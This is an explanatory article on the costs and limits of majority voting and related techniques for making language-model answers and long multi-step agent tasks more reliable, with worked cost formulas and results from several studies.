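Recent benchmarks such as Humanity's First Exam and Humanity's Sixth Sense average several runs per question. Companies' own tables are harder to interpret because they often combine scores from several sources. *The table was honest* (Onyx Digital Intelligence, 2026) examines xAI's table for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026. The table was not one-sided, since competitors held the best score on seven of its ten benchmarks. But according to a footnote, the scores for other companies' models are "the best of self-reported or publicly available results".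 Such scores can come from tests with different reasoning settings, tools or numbers of attempts.

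## What voting costs and how to decide whether to use it

A vote over five runs costs up to five times as much as a single answer. Whether it is worth the price depends on how many errors the extra runs remove and how serious each of those errors would have been for the user.

### The price of extra runs

AI companies usually charge separately for the tokens in the prompt and the tokens the model writes, including its reasoning. Majority voting multiplies the second charge by k. The prompt stays the same, so a company that uses prefix caching may charge less for repeats of it. If one run costs I for the prompt and O for the output, and a reused prompt costs a fraction r of the full price, then

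cost of k runs = I × (1 + r(k − 1)) + k × O

Suppose a run costs one cent in total and a reused prompt costs a tenth of the full price. With a short question and long reasoning, the prompt might account for 0.2 cents, and five runs cost 4.3 cents. With a long document and a short answer, the prompt might account for 0.8 cents, and five runs cost 2.1 cents. Without the discount, five runs cost five cents in both cases.

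Software can send all k requests at once, so the user waits only for the slowest run. This saves time but no money, because the model still writes k answers.

### When the gain is worth the price

Let g be the gain in accuracy from voting, L the average cost of a wrong answer, and c the price of one run. Voting pays for itself if

g × L > (k − 1) × c

Dividing the right-hand side by g gives the price of each corrected error. On the mixed test of 1,000 questions, a single run scores 97% and five votes add 0.355 percentage points. At one cent per run, the four extra runs cost four cents per question, so each corrected error costs 0.04 / 0.00355, or about $11. Over 10,000 questions, the user pays an extra $400 for about 36 fewer wrong answers. That is a low price for preventing wrong customer refunds, but a high one for preventing bad film recommendations.

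The cost of correcting an error by voting depends heavily on the type of error. If every question had a success rate of 0.97, single-run accuracy would be the same, but each corrected error would cost only $1.34. If all the errors were systematic, voting would correct none of them at any price.

The first extra runs are also the best value. The table shows the results for the mixed test.

| Votes | Extra cost per 1,000 questions | Errors corrected | Average cost per corrected error | Cost per error corrected by the latest increase |
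|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $20 | 2.4 | $8 | $8 |
| 5 | $40 | 3.6 | $11 | $17 |
| 11 | $100 | 4.7 | $21 | $52 |

If an error costs $12, five votes are better than a single run, but three are better still, because going from three to five costs $17 per additional error corrected. The user should therefore apply the rule to each increase in k separately.

Measuring g is the hard part. If a tester compares one run with one five-run vote on each of the 1,000 questions, the expected difference is 3.6 errors, with a margin of error of about five, so a real gain of this size could easily look like a loss. Collecting many runs per question and averaging over the possible votes gives a more precise estimate, but the tester has to keep the answers themselves, not just a record of whether each one was correct. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows why with a question that a model answered correctly eight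 times and wrongly 12 times. A vote over nine of those 20 answers is correct 20.5% of the time if all the wrong answers agree, and 97.8% if they all differ.

### Why voting never lowers the cost of a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, take a different approach and calculate the average price of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

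Cost-of-pass is the average cost of getting a correct answer. If each attempt costs one cent and half of them succeed, the cost-of-pass is two cents. Researchers tested majority voting on six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with six sets of questions that ranged from two-digit addition to AIME. Voting reduced the lowest cost-of-pass among the models by 0% on every set, with either three or four votes.

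The 0% follows from how the measure is defined. A vote can be correct only if at least one run is correct, and the chance of that is at most k times the chance that a single run is correct. If k runs cost k times as much as one, voting cannot lower the cost of a correct answer, so we can't infer from the 0% how many errors voting corrects.

Cost-of-pass suits tasks where a failure only means paying for another attempt, such as writing a program that has to pass unit tests. It ignores the harm from wrong answers that nobody notices, which is the main risk with easy questions. For those, a better measure is the total cost per question, k × c + (1 − accuracy) × L, which leads to the rule above.

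Two other techniques did lower the cost-of-pass. In self-refinement, the model criticises and revises its own answer. This reduced the cost by 24.9% on GPQA Diamond but did not reduce it on four of the six sets. With TALE-EP, the model estimates how many tokens it needs and tries to stay within that budget. This reduced the cost by 66.6% on GSM8K and 50% on GPQA Diamond.

### Other uses of the same money

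The five cents spent on a vote could instead pay for one run of a stronger model that costs five times as much. On the mixed test, the stronger model is the better choice if its error rate is below 2.64%, the rate with five votes. This is possible because it may not share the first model's systematic errors.

Erol and colleagues also estimated costs when a human expert can take over problems that a model cannot solve cheaply. On GSM8K, the average cost per problem was 19 cents with Llama-3.1-8B and 11 cents with o3-mini, a reasoning model that left less work for the expert. On two-digit addition, which every model did well, o3-mini cost about 23 times as much as Llama. A stronger model is worth paying for only if the cheaper one makes enough errors that the savings on expert work exceed the stronger model's extra cost.

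A higher reasoning setting makes the model reason for longer, which, like voting, uses more output tokens. It helps far less with images than with text, and it can lower accuracy when a prompt contains irrelevant details. A user can compare it with voting by picking a setting and a number of votes that cost the same, then testing both on the same questions.

A calculator can add numbers and a short program can count letters correctly every time, with very little computation. These tools remove both random and systematic errors, as long as the model gives them the right input. They cannot count the mugs in a photograph if the model has to find the mugs first. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues combine code with voting by having the model solve a problem once in words and once as a program. Agreement between two different methods should be better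 evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two runs of the same method.

If a **checker**, either a program or a person, can recognise the correct answer, one correct run is enough. On a two-answer question with a success rate of 0.51, voting needs nearly 10,000 runs to reach 97.5% accuracy, while a perfect checker needs six runs to exceed 98%. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general result: when the gap between the two most common answers shrinks tenfold, voting needs about 100 times as many runs, and a perfect checker needs at most about ten times as many. But real checkers make mistakes, and a language model that checks another may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

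### What falling prices change

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average fall since 2023 at 47% per quarter. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year.

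If the price of a run fell 13-fold and nothing else changed, each corrected error on the mixed test would cost 87 cents instead of $11. Voting would then be worthwhile for much less serious errors. But lower prices do not raise the voting ceiling, so a vote that corrects nothing still wastes money. The alternatives become cheaper too, and a budget that once paid for five runs of a weak model may now pay for one run of a much better one.

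Epoch AI's figure also describes the price of a fixed level of performance, which usually falls because newer models reach that level more cheaply. But a user who always buys the strongest model may pay as much per run as before, and if that model makes fewer random errors, there are fewer for voting to correct. If g fell as fast as c, each corrected error would still cost $11.

### Stopping when the answers agree

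The simplest way to reduce the cost of a five-run vote is to send three requests at once and send the other two only if the first three answers are not identical. Three identical answers are already a majority, so skipping the last two runs never changes the result. On the mixed test, this takes just over three runs per question on average if the model repeats the same wrong answer on the questions it always fails. Each corrected error then costs about $5.70 instead of $11.

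Larger votes offer more room to save runs because questions differ widely in how many they need. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that in the worst case the number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities of the two most common answers. If a model splits 60% to 40% between two answers, finding the more common one with 99% confidence takes about 130 runs, compared with about 535 for a 55% to 45% split.

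Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced a stopping rule called Adaptive-Consistency, which works as follows:

1. Run the model once and add its answer to the tally.
2. Find the vote counts of the two most common answers, v₁ and v₂.
3. Calculate q, the probability that the answer in second place is really the one the model prefers.
4. If q is below 5%, stop and return the leading answer.
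5. Otherwise, go back to step 1, unless the number of runs has reached a maximum, such as 40.

Before the first run, the rule treats every possible split between the two answers as equally likely. This gives

q = ∫ Beta(x; v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) dx, from x = 0 to x = 0.5

where Beta is a standard probability distribution for an unknown proportion. After three identical answers, q is 1/16, or 6.3%, so the rule continues. After four, it is 1/32, or 3.1%, and the rule stops. If one run disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes to one.

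GPT-3.5-Turbo needed ten runs per question on average instead of 40, and the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7. Average accuracy across all the tests fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, but a 0.1-point loss would cancel more than a quarter of the 0.355-point gain on the mixed test. The savings also look large because they are measured against 40 runs. A rule that needs at least four runs can save only one compared with a fixed vote over five, and it may use many more than five on a close question.

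Stopping rules can also make the user wait. *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) points out that the delay grows in proportion to the number of batches, because each batch must finish before the next starts. If the first batch has three requests and the second has the other two, the user waits for at most two batches.

### Dividing a budget among many questions

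A company with thousands of questions to answer can give some of them more runs than others. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Feng, Alonso and Odonnat, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) describes a method for doing this, called Blend-ASC. The user sets the total number of runs, and the method gives each new run to the question whose vote looks least settled.

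Blend-ASC ranks the questions in two ways. The first uses Adaptive-Consistency's calculation, which works well when there are few runs, and the second uses a stricter test that works better when there are many. Blend-ASC steadily shifts weight from the first ranking to the second as it uses up its budget, and it caps each question at 16 times the average number of runs.

Blend-ASC matched the accuracy of 64 votes per question with 6.8 times fewer runs on average at temperature 0.8, but only 3.1 times fewer at temperature 1.0. Feng and colleagues tested it only on questions whose most common answer was correct. In ordinary use, it would also use runs on questions where a wrong answer narrowly leads, and extra runs lower accuracy on those.

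*Route-Verify-Vote* includes both kinds of question. Its method keeps adding runs to a question only when the leading answer is narrowly ahead. Of 1,000 questions, 387 still needed more runs at the second stage, 152 at the fourth and one at the last. This method brought accuracy to 77.3%. Giving 40% of the questions to a pair of models then raised accuracy to 79.4% without adding runs.

### Using the model's confidence

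Several methods use information from each run beyond its final answer. Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC) gives more weight to votes with higher confidence scores. Petullo, George and colleagues (2026) point out in *VecCISC* that these scores usually require a second model to read every run's reasoning, which adds to the cost. Their method first removes reasoning that is garbled or repeats another run's, so the second model has less to read.

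*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes ReASC, which accepts the first answer if the model's confidence is high enough. Otherwise it samples more runs and gives confident ones more weight when deciding whether to stop. DeepConf, from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), abandons a run partway through if the model's confidence drops too far.

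ASC-D, the method of Huang and colleagues, uses the probabilities the model gives to every option at the end of each run. In one run, Llama-3.2-3B gave options A to D probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10, which is more informative than a single vote for B. The advantage disappears when the model puts almost all the probability on one option in each run, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Bahuguna's test.

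*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) describes RISC, a small program trained to choose among the answers. Its choice is based on how often each answer appears, how long it is, how close its meaning is to the others, and how coherent and similar the reasoning behind it is.

| Method | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| CISC | More than 40% fewer runs | Plain voting with the same accuracy |
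| VecCISC | 47% fewer tokens | CISC |
| ReASC | About 70% less computation on GSM8K with Gemma-3-4B | Plain voting |
| DeepConf | 43% to 84% fewer tokens | Plain voting over 512 runs |
| ASC-D | 46% to 96% fewer runs on MMLU-Redux | Stopping rules that use only the answers |
| RISC | 82% fewer runs on PopQA, a test of obscure facts | Plain voting over 99 runs |

These savings are hard to reconcile with Althoubi's finding that weighted votes were no more accurate than plain ones and nearly always chose the same answer. One possible explanation is that accuracy barely rises after the first few votes. Plain voting can then need dozens of extra runs to match a tiny improvement in accuracy, so a weighted method can save 40% of the runs while changing very few answers. A user who needs only five votes would save far less.

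A small loss of accuracy also matters more when errors are rare. With Gemma-3-27B on GSM8K, ReASC's weighted stopping rule used 41% less computation than a rule that only counted answers, and accuracy fell from 96.92% to 96.53%. That 0.39-point drop means about an eighth more errors.

RISC can in principle correct systematic errors, because it does not have to choose the most common answer. Llama-3.1-8B attributed the novel *Intensity* to Stephen King in 47 runs and to its real author, Dean Koontz, in 42. Plain voting would choose King, and so would RISC if it relied only on its measure of closeness in meaning. On PopQA, RISC was four to seven points more accurate than plain voting with the same number of runs, but on MATH-500 it was only competitive with the other methods.

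### Voting only on selected questions

Another way to save money is to run the model once and vote only if the first answer looks doubtful. If a selector sends a share s of the questions to a vote and the first run counts as one of the k votes, the average number of runs per question is

1 + (k − 1) × s

If voting is used only on a share s of the questions, and those questions provide a share h of the total gain, the price of each corrected error is multiplied by s/h. On the mixed test, a selector that picks 10% of the questions and captures 80% of the gain would reduce that price from $11 to $1.41. Picking questions at random would leave it unchanged.

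*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an ideal selector with real ones on GSM8K and MATH-500. The study used two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each in a standard and a compressed version. For every problem, it recorded one answer at temperature 0 and the result of a vote over five runs.

The ideal selector votes only when voting would turn a wrong answer into a right one. No real system can do this, because it requires having the correct answers already. The selector used 23% to 30% as much computation as voting on every problem, and its accuracy was 1.09 to 1.74 times as high. The extra accuracy came entirely from not voting on the 3% to 10.5% of problems where voting turned a right answer into a wrong one.

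The real selectors used signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer and the length of the question. The best one for each model skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and saved 36% to 79% of the computation. It kept about 98% to 99% of the accuracy of voting on every problem, whereas the ideal selector was much more accurate than voting every time. The 98% to 99% estimates are uncertain, since the lower ends of their confidence intervals were between 76% and 86%. The researchers also chose each selector's cut-off on the same problems they used to report its results.

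The selector that skipped 99% of the votes had in effect learned not to vote at all, which was sensible because voting raised that model's score by only half a point.

Keeping 98% of the accuracy of voting is a poor target for easy questions. On the mixed test, five votes give 97.36% accuracy, and 98% of that is 95.4%, which is worse than a single run. A selector for easy questions should instead have a limit on the number of errors it adds.

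### Disagreement as a reason not to answer

When runs disagree, the software can reply "I don't know", try another model or ask a person instead of returning the majority answer. Suppose a company runs each question on the mixed test three times and has a person check those with differing answers, about 12 of the 1,000. If the person is always right, the expected number of random errors falls from five to 0.2, compared with 1.4 after a vote over five runs. At a dollar per check, each corrected error costs about $6.70.

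Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, use disagreement to stop agents from making wrong function calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a booking system. The model writes the same call two to five times. A small classifier measures how much the versions differ and replaces the call with "I don't know" if they look unreliable. The researchers score the result as

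(correct calls − incorrect calls) / all calls

If "I don't know" counts as zero and a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold becomes L / (1 + L). At L = 9, the agent should answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right.

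Using only the text of the calls, the filter raised a small Llama model's score from 0.34 to 0.45 on APIGen, a large set of function-calling tasks. Adding the model's probabilities and internal activity raised it to 0.54. The text-only filter improved the score on seven of eight test sets and lowered it slightly on the other. The starting scores were somewhat low because a group of repeated calls counted as correct only if every call in it was correct.

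The filter can flag calls as disagreeing when they differ only in format, for example when one contains "3x^2" and another "3*x^2". Normalizing the calls first would prevent many of these false alarms.

The filter also misses errors that the model repeats. In one case, all five calls were asked to average a list of decimal numbers and treated them as whole numbers. Because the calls agreed, the filter did not block them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that extra votes can produce "a confident shared error".

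Adaptive-Consistency has the same weakness. It stops after four identical answers because there is then about a 97% probability that this is the model's most common answer, but the most common answer may be wrong. The more consistently a model makes a mistake, the fewer samples the method takes before stopping.

On the mixed test, the three-run check would not flag the 25 questions that the model always fails if the model gives the same wrong answer each time. A company can estimate how many such errors it has by checking a random sample of the unanimous answers. In a sample of 200, about five would be wrong.

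## Voting in tasks made of many simple steps

An error rate that is harmless on a single question can make a long task likely to fail. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, the chance of finishing is p^n. With 99.9% accuracy per step, a model finishes a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. If it answers each step three times and takes the majority, errors fall from one step in 1,000 to about three in a million, and the chance of finishing rises to 99.7%.

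| Steps | One answer per step | Three votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 97.0% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0% | 5.0% |

At one cent per answer, the extra votes on 1,000 steps cost $20. They are worth buying if a failed task costs the user more than about $32.

This calculation assumes that a program can tell whether two answers to a step are the same, that errors are random and independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task because it can't be repaired later.

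### A million moves without a mistake

The strongest case for voting comes from an experiment by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models that write out the whole solution in one go usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost always fail with more.

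The researchers' system, MAKER, sends the model a separate request for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt without any of the earlier reasoning.

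For each move, the software collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has only one rival, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a probability t of completing all s steps, the smallest sufficient lead is

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

The table gives this lead for a 95% chance of finishing without an error.

| Accuracy per step | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
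|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A vote takes about k / (2p − 1) answers on average, where p is the accuracy per step, so at 99.9% accuracy, a task a thousand times as long needs about one more answer per step. Voting on long stretches of the task would be far less efficient. At 99% accuracy per step, only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step stretch would be entirely correct.

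To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a sample of steps and projected the cost of the full run. They picked GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning phase. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors, but its higher price outweighed that advantage. Choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. With this model, an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, so the run required more than three million answers. The shortest answers were about 256 tokens long, so the run produced at least 800 million tokens.

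MAKER also discards answers that are malformed or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten of the answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 of the shorter ones. In one long answer, the model wrongly treated moving disk 2 from underneath disk 1 as legal. It therefore counted three legal moves, although the instructions said there would be one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. Overlong answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding flawed answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

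MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 took 18. In some answers at that step, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and made an illegal move. It recorded the resulting position in two different ways, which split the votes for that move.

A preliminary test could easily have missed steps like this. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and it never failed the same step twice. But if the model had always failed on the same 70 of the million steps, a sample of that size would have missed all 70 about half the time, and any one of them would have ruined the full run.

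### Why the result may not carry over

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the achievement as executing a known plan flawlessly. The researchers knew every step in advance, and the model needed only the current position and last move to choose the next one. Each step also had one correct answer, so a program could compare votes exactly.

Most work lacks these features. Someone who asks a model to plan an office move first has to decide what the steps are, and the model's most common plan may be a bad one. Exact matching also can't count votes on free text such as plans. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs extending to steps that call for ideas. In an early test, they had GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into smaller ones and vote on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and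 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication still has a standard procedure and a single correct answer.

Voting can fail even when the model is given the plan. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers swap places along a row. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. As in MAKER, the model got the strategy in the prompt and gave one move per request, and each move was chosen by sampling answers until one led by three votes.

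OpenAI's o4-mini completed the puzzle in 76% of runs with n = 11, 16% with n = 12 and none with n = 13. It was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. It often made these errors when copying the board, dropping a checker from a long row of red ones. GPT-5.2 instead added an extra blue checker. Long rows of identical items also made models lose count in the Stanford counting test.

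Longer puzzles were not always harder for GPT-5.2. With voting, it succeeded in all runs at n = 14, in no runs at n = 15 and in 96% of runs at n = 16. The outcome depended on whether the puzzle contained a move that the model usually got wrong.

A model can have a high average accuracy per step and still usually get one particular step wrong. Suppose it always gets 999 of 1,000 steps right, but gets the remaining one right only 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 99.94%, yet it completes the task only 40% of the time. Voting on each step lowers that further, because the wrong answer to the hard step usually gets the most votes.

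When votes on a move disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé instead asked the model to write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position or the one before, and counted votes from these longer answers. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier. The full method raised o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 from zero to 76%, but used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting.

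### How small gains lengthen a task

The same multiplication that makes long tasks fragile also makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define a horizon as the number of steps a model can complete with a given probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At s = 50%, the horizon is 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step, 693 with 99.9% and 6,931 with 99.99%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to accuracy but makes the horizon ten times as long. This is one way METR's time horizons could keep doubling while scores on short questions barely change.

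To test execution without planning, the researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, completed 15 turns without an error in less than half of its runs. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although the task required no extra knowledge.

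Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With a correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*, and larger models were no less prone to this. It may happen because models are trained to continue text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a history full of them.

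Reasoning models did not show this effect. Qwen3 with reasoning switched on was equally accurate at turn 100 whether its earlier answers were right or wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model focus on solving the task instead of continuing the text. The model's earlier reasoning was also no longer in its context, which may have helped it treat each turn separately.

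Reasoning also let models handle many more additions in a single reply. The longest list that GPT-5 could add up correctly at least 80% of the time had 2,176 numbers, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, these lengths would imply an error rate of about 0.01% per step for GPT-5 and 0.19% for Gemini. A test of single additions would hardly separate these two models, even though GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long.

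Majority voting helped much less on this task. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy improved only slightly when it was given as many tokens for parallel votes as it would have used to reason step by step. One likely reason is that its earlier answers stayed in the prompt, so every vote at a given turn started from the same mistakes. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved accuracy, which suggests MAKER benefits from its short prompts as well as from voting.

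### Agents whose actions have consequences

An agent's complete attempts at a task can be put to a vote if they have no lasting effects, as when the research agent SLEUTH only had to return an answer. This doesn't work when the agent deletes files, sends emails or issues refunds, because every attempt would take effect. Software can also hold a vote on each proposed action before carrying it out, but several different commands may be equally good next steps, so correct proposals can split the vote.

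Methods other than voting can also make agents more reliable. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) studied rules that step in when an agent is about to repeat a known mistake. They are co-founders of Failproof AI, which develops the software that applies the rules, so they have a financial interest in the results.

Researchers tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. Some agents did the hard part of a task and then spoiled the result. One agent started a working server and then ended its session, which shut the server down. Another had to recover a damaged database, but it altered the evidence by opening the only copy before saving a log it needed.

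The researchers read the failed attempts and wrote rules for mistakes that an observer could spot in time. Each rule checks the task description to see whether it applies, then monitors the agent's actions. If the agent reaches the risky point, the rule adds a short instruction or blocks the command. For example, the server rule adds an instruction to restart the server so that it keeps running after the session ends, and then to check that it responds.

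The table gives results from two attempts per task, without and with the rules.

| Model | At least one success (pass@2) | Two successes (pass^2) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.0% → 72.4% | 50.6% → 54.0% | −5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.6% → 80.5% | 55.2% → 60.9% | +0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.2% → 87.4% | 64.4% → 73.6% | +47.7% |

With the rules, the number of tasks Sol solved on both attempts rose by eight, but the number it solved at least once rose by only one. The rules therefore mostly made Sol more consistent on tasks it could already do. They added $53 to the cost of Sol's 174 attempts and produced nine more successes, or about $6 per additional success.

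Sol's average success rate rose from 75.3% to 80.5%, but neither this gain (p = 0.09) nor the smaller models' gains were statistically significant. The researchers also developed the rules on the same benchmark they used to test them, so the rules may work less well on new tasks.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the content of the rules matters. On the 14 tasks to which its rules applied, Terra succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the rules and 11 without them. It succeeded in 10 when it got generic advice to review its work at the points where the rules would have appeared, 11 when told to verify its result, and 12 when asked to reconsider. The main comparison, between the rules and the generic advice, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061).

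### When a later step can repair an earlier one

The formula p^n treats every error as final, but an agent may notice a failed command and try another. If each step has an error rate e and the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the chance of finishing becomes

(1 − e × (1 − r))^n

In a task of 1,000 steps with a 0.1% error rate per step, repairing half the errors raises the chance of finishing from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. The agent would have to repair 99.7% of its errors to match three independent votes per step. But repair can also correct systematic errors, because an error message or a failed test gives the agent information that another vote would not.

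Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA resembled this effect. The share was 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. They caution that whether a particular step was wrong is often a matter of judgement.

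*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) points out that errors may also cluster in certain tasks. If half of all 1,000-step tasks carry no risk of error and the other half have an error rate of 0.2% per step, the average rate is still 0.1%. But the model completes 57% of the tasks without error, compared with 37% if every step had the same 0.1% error rate.

Research on agents has not established a single curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success declines geometrically with the number of steps, as p^n predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. It describes agent runs as either going well or going badly off course, with no reliable way to predict which.

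How many steps an agent can reliably complete also depends on the kind of task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents controlling a physical or simulated body can fail after a few actions, while web agents can stay reliable over a similar number. This may be partly because mistakes are easier to undo on the web, where an agent can often return to the previous page, whereas a robot cannot undo dropping a glass.
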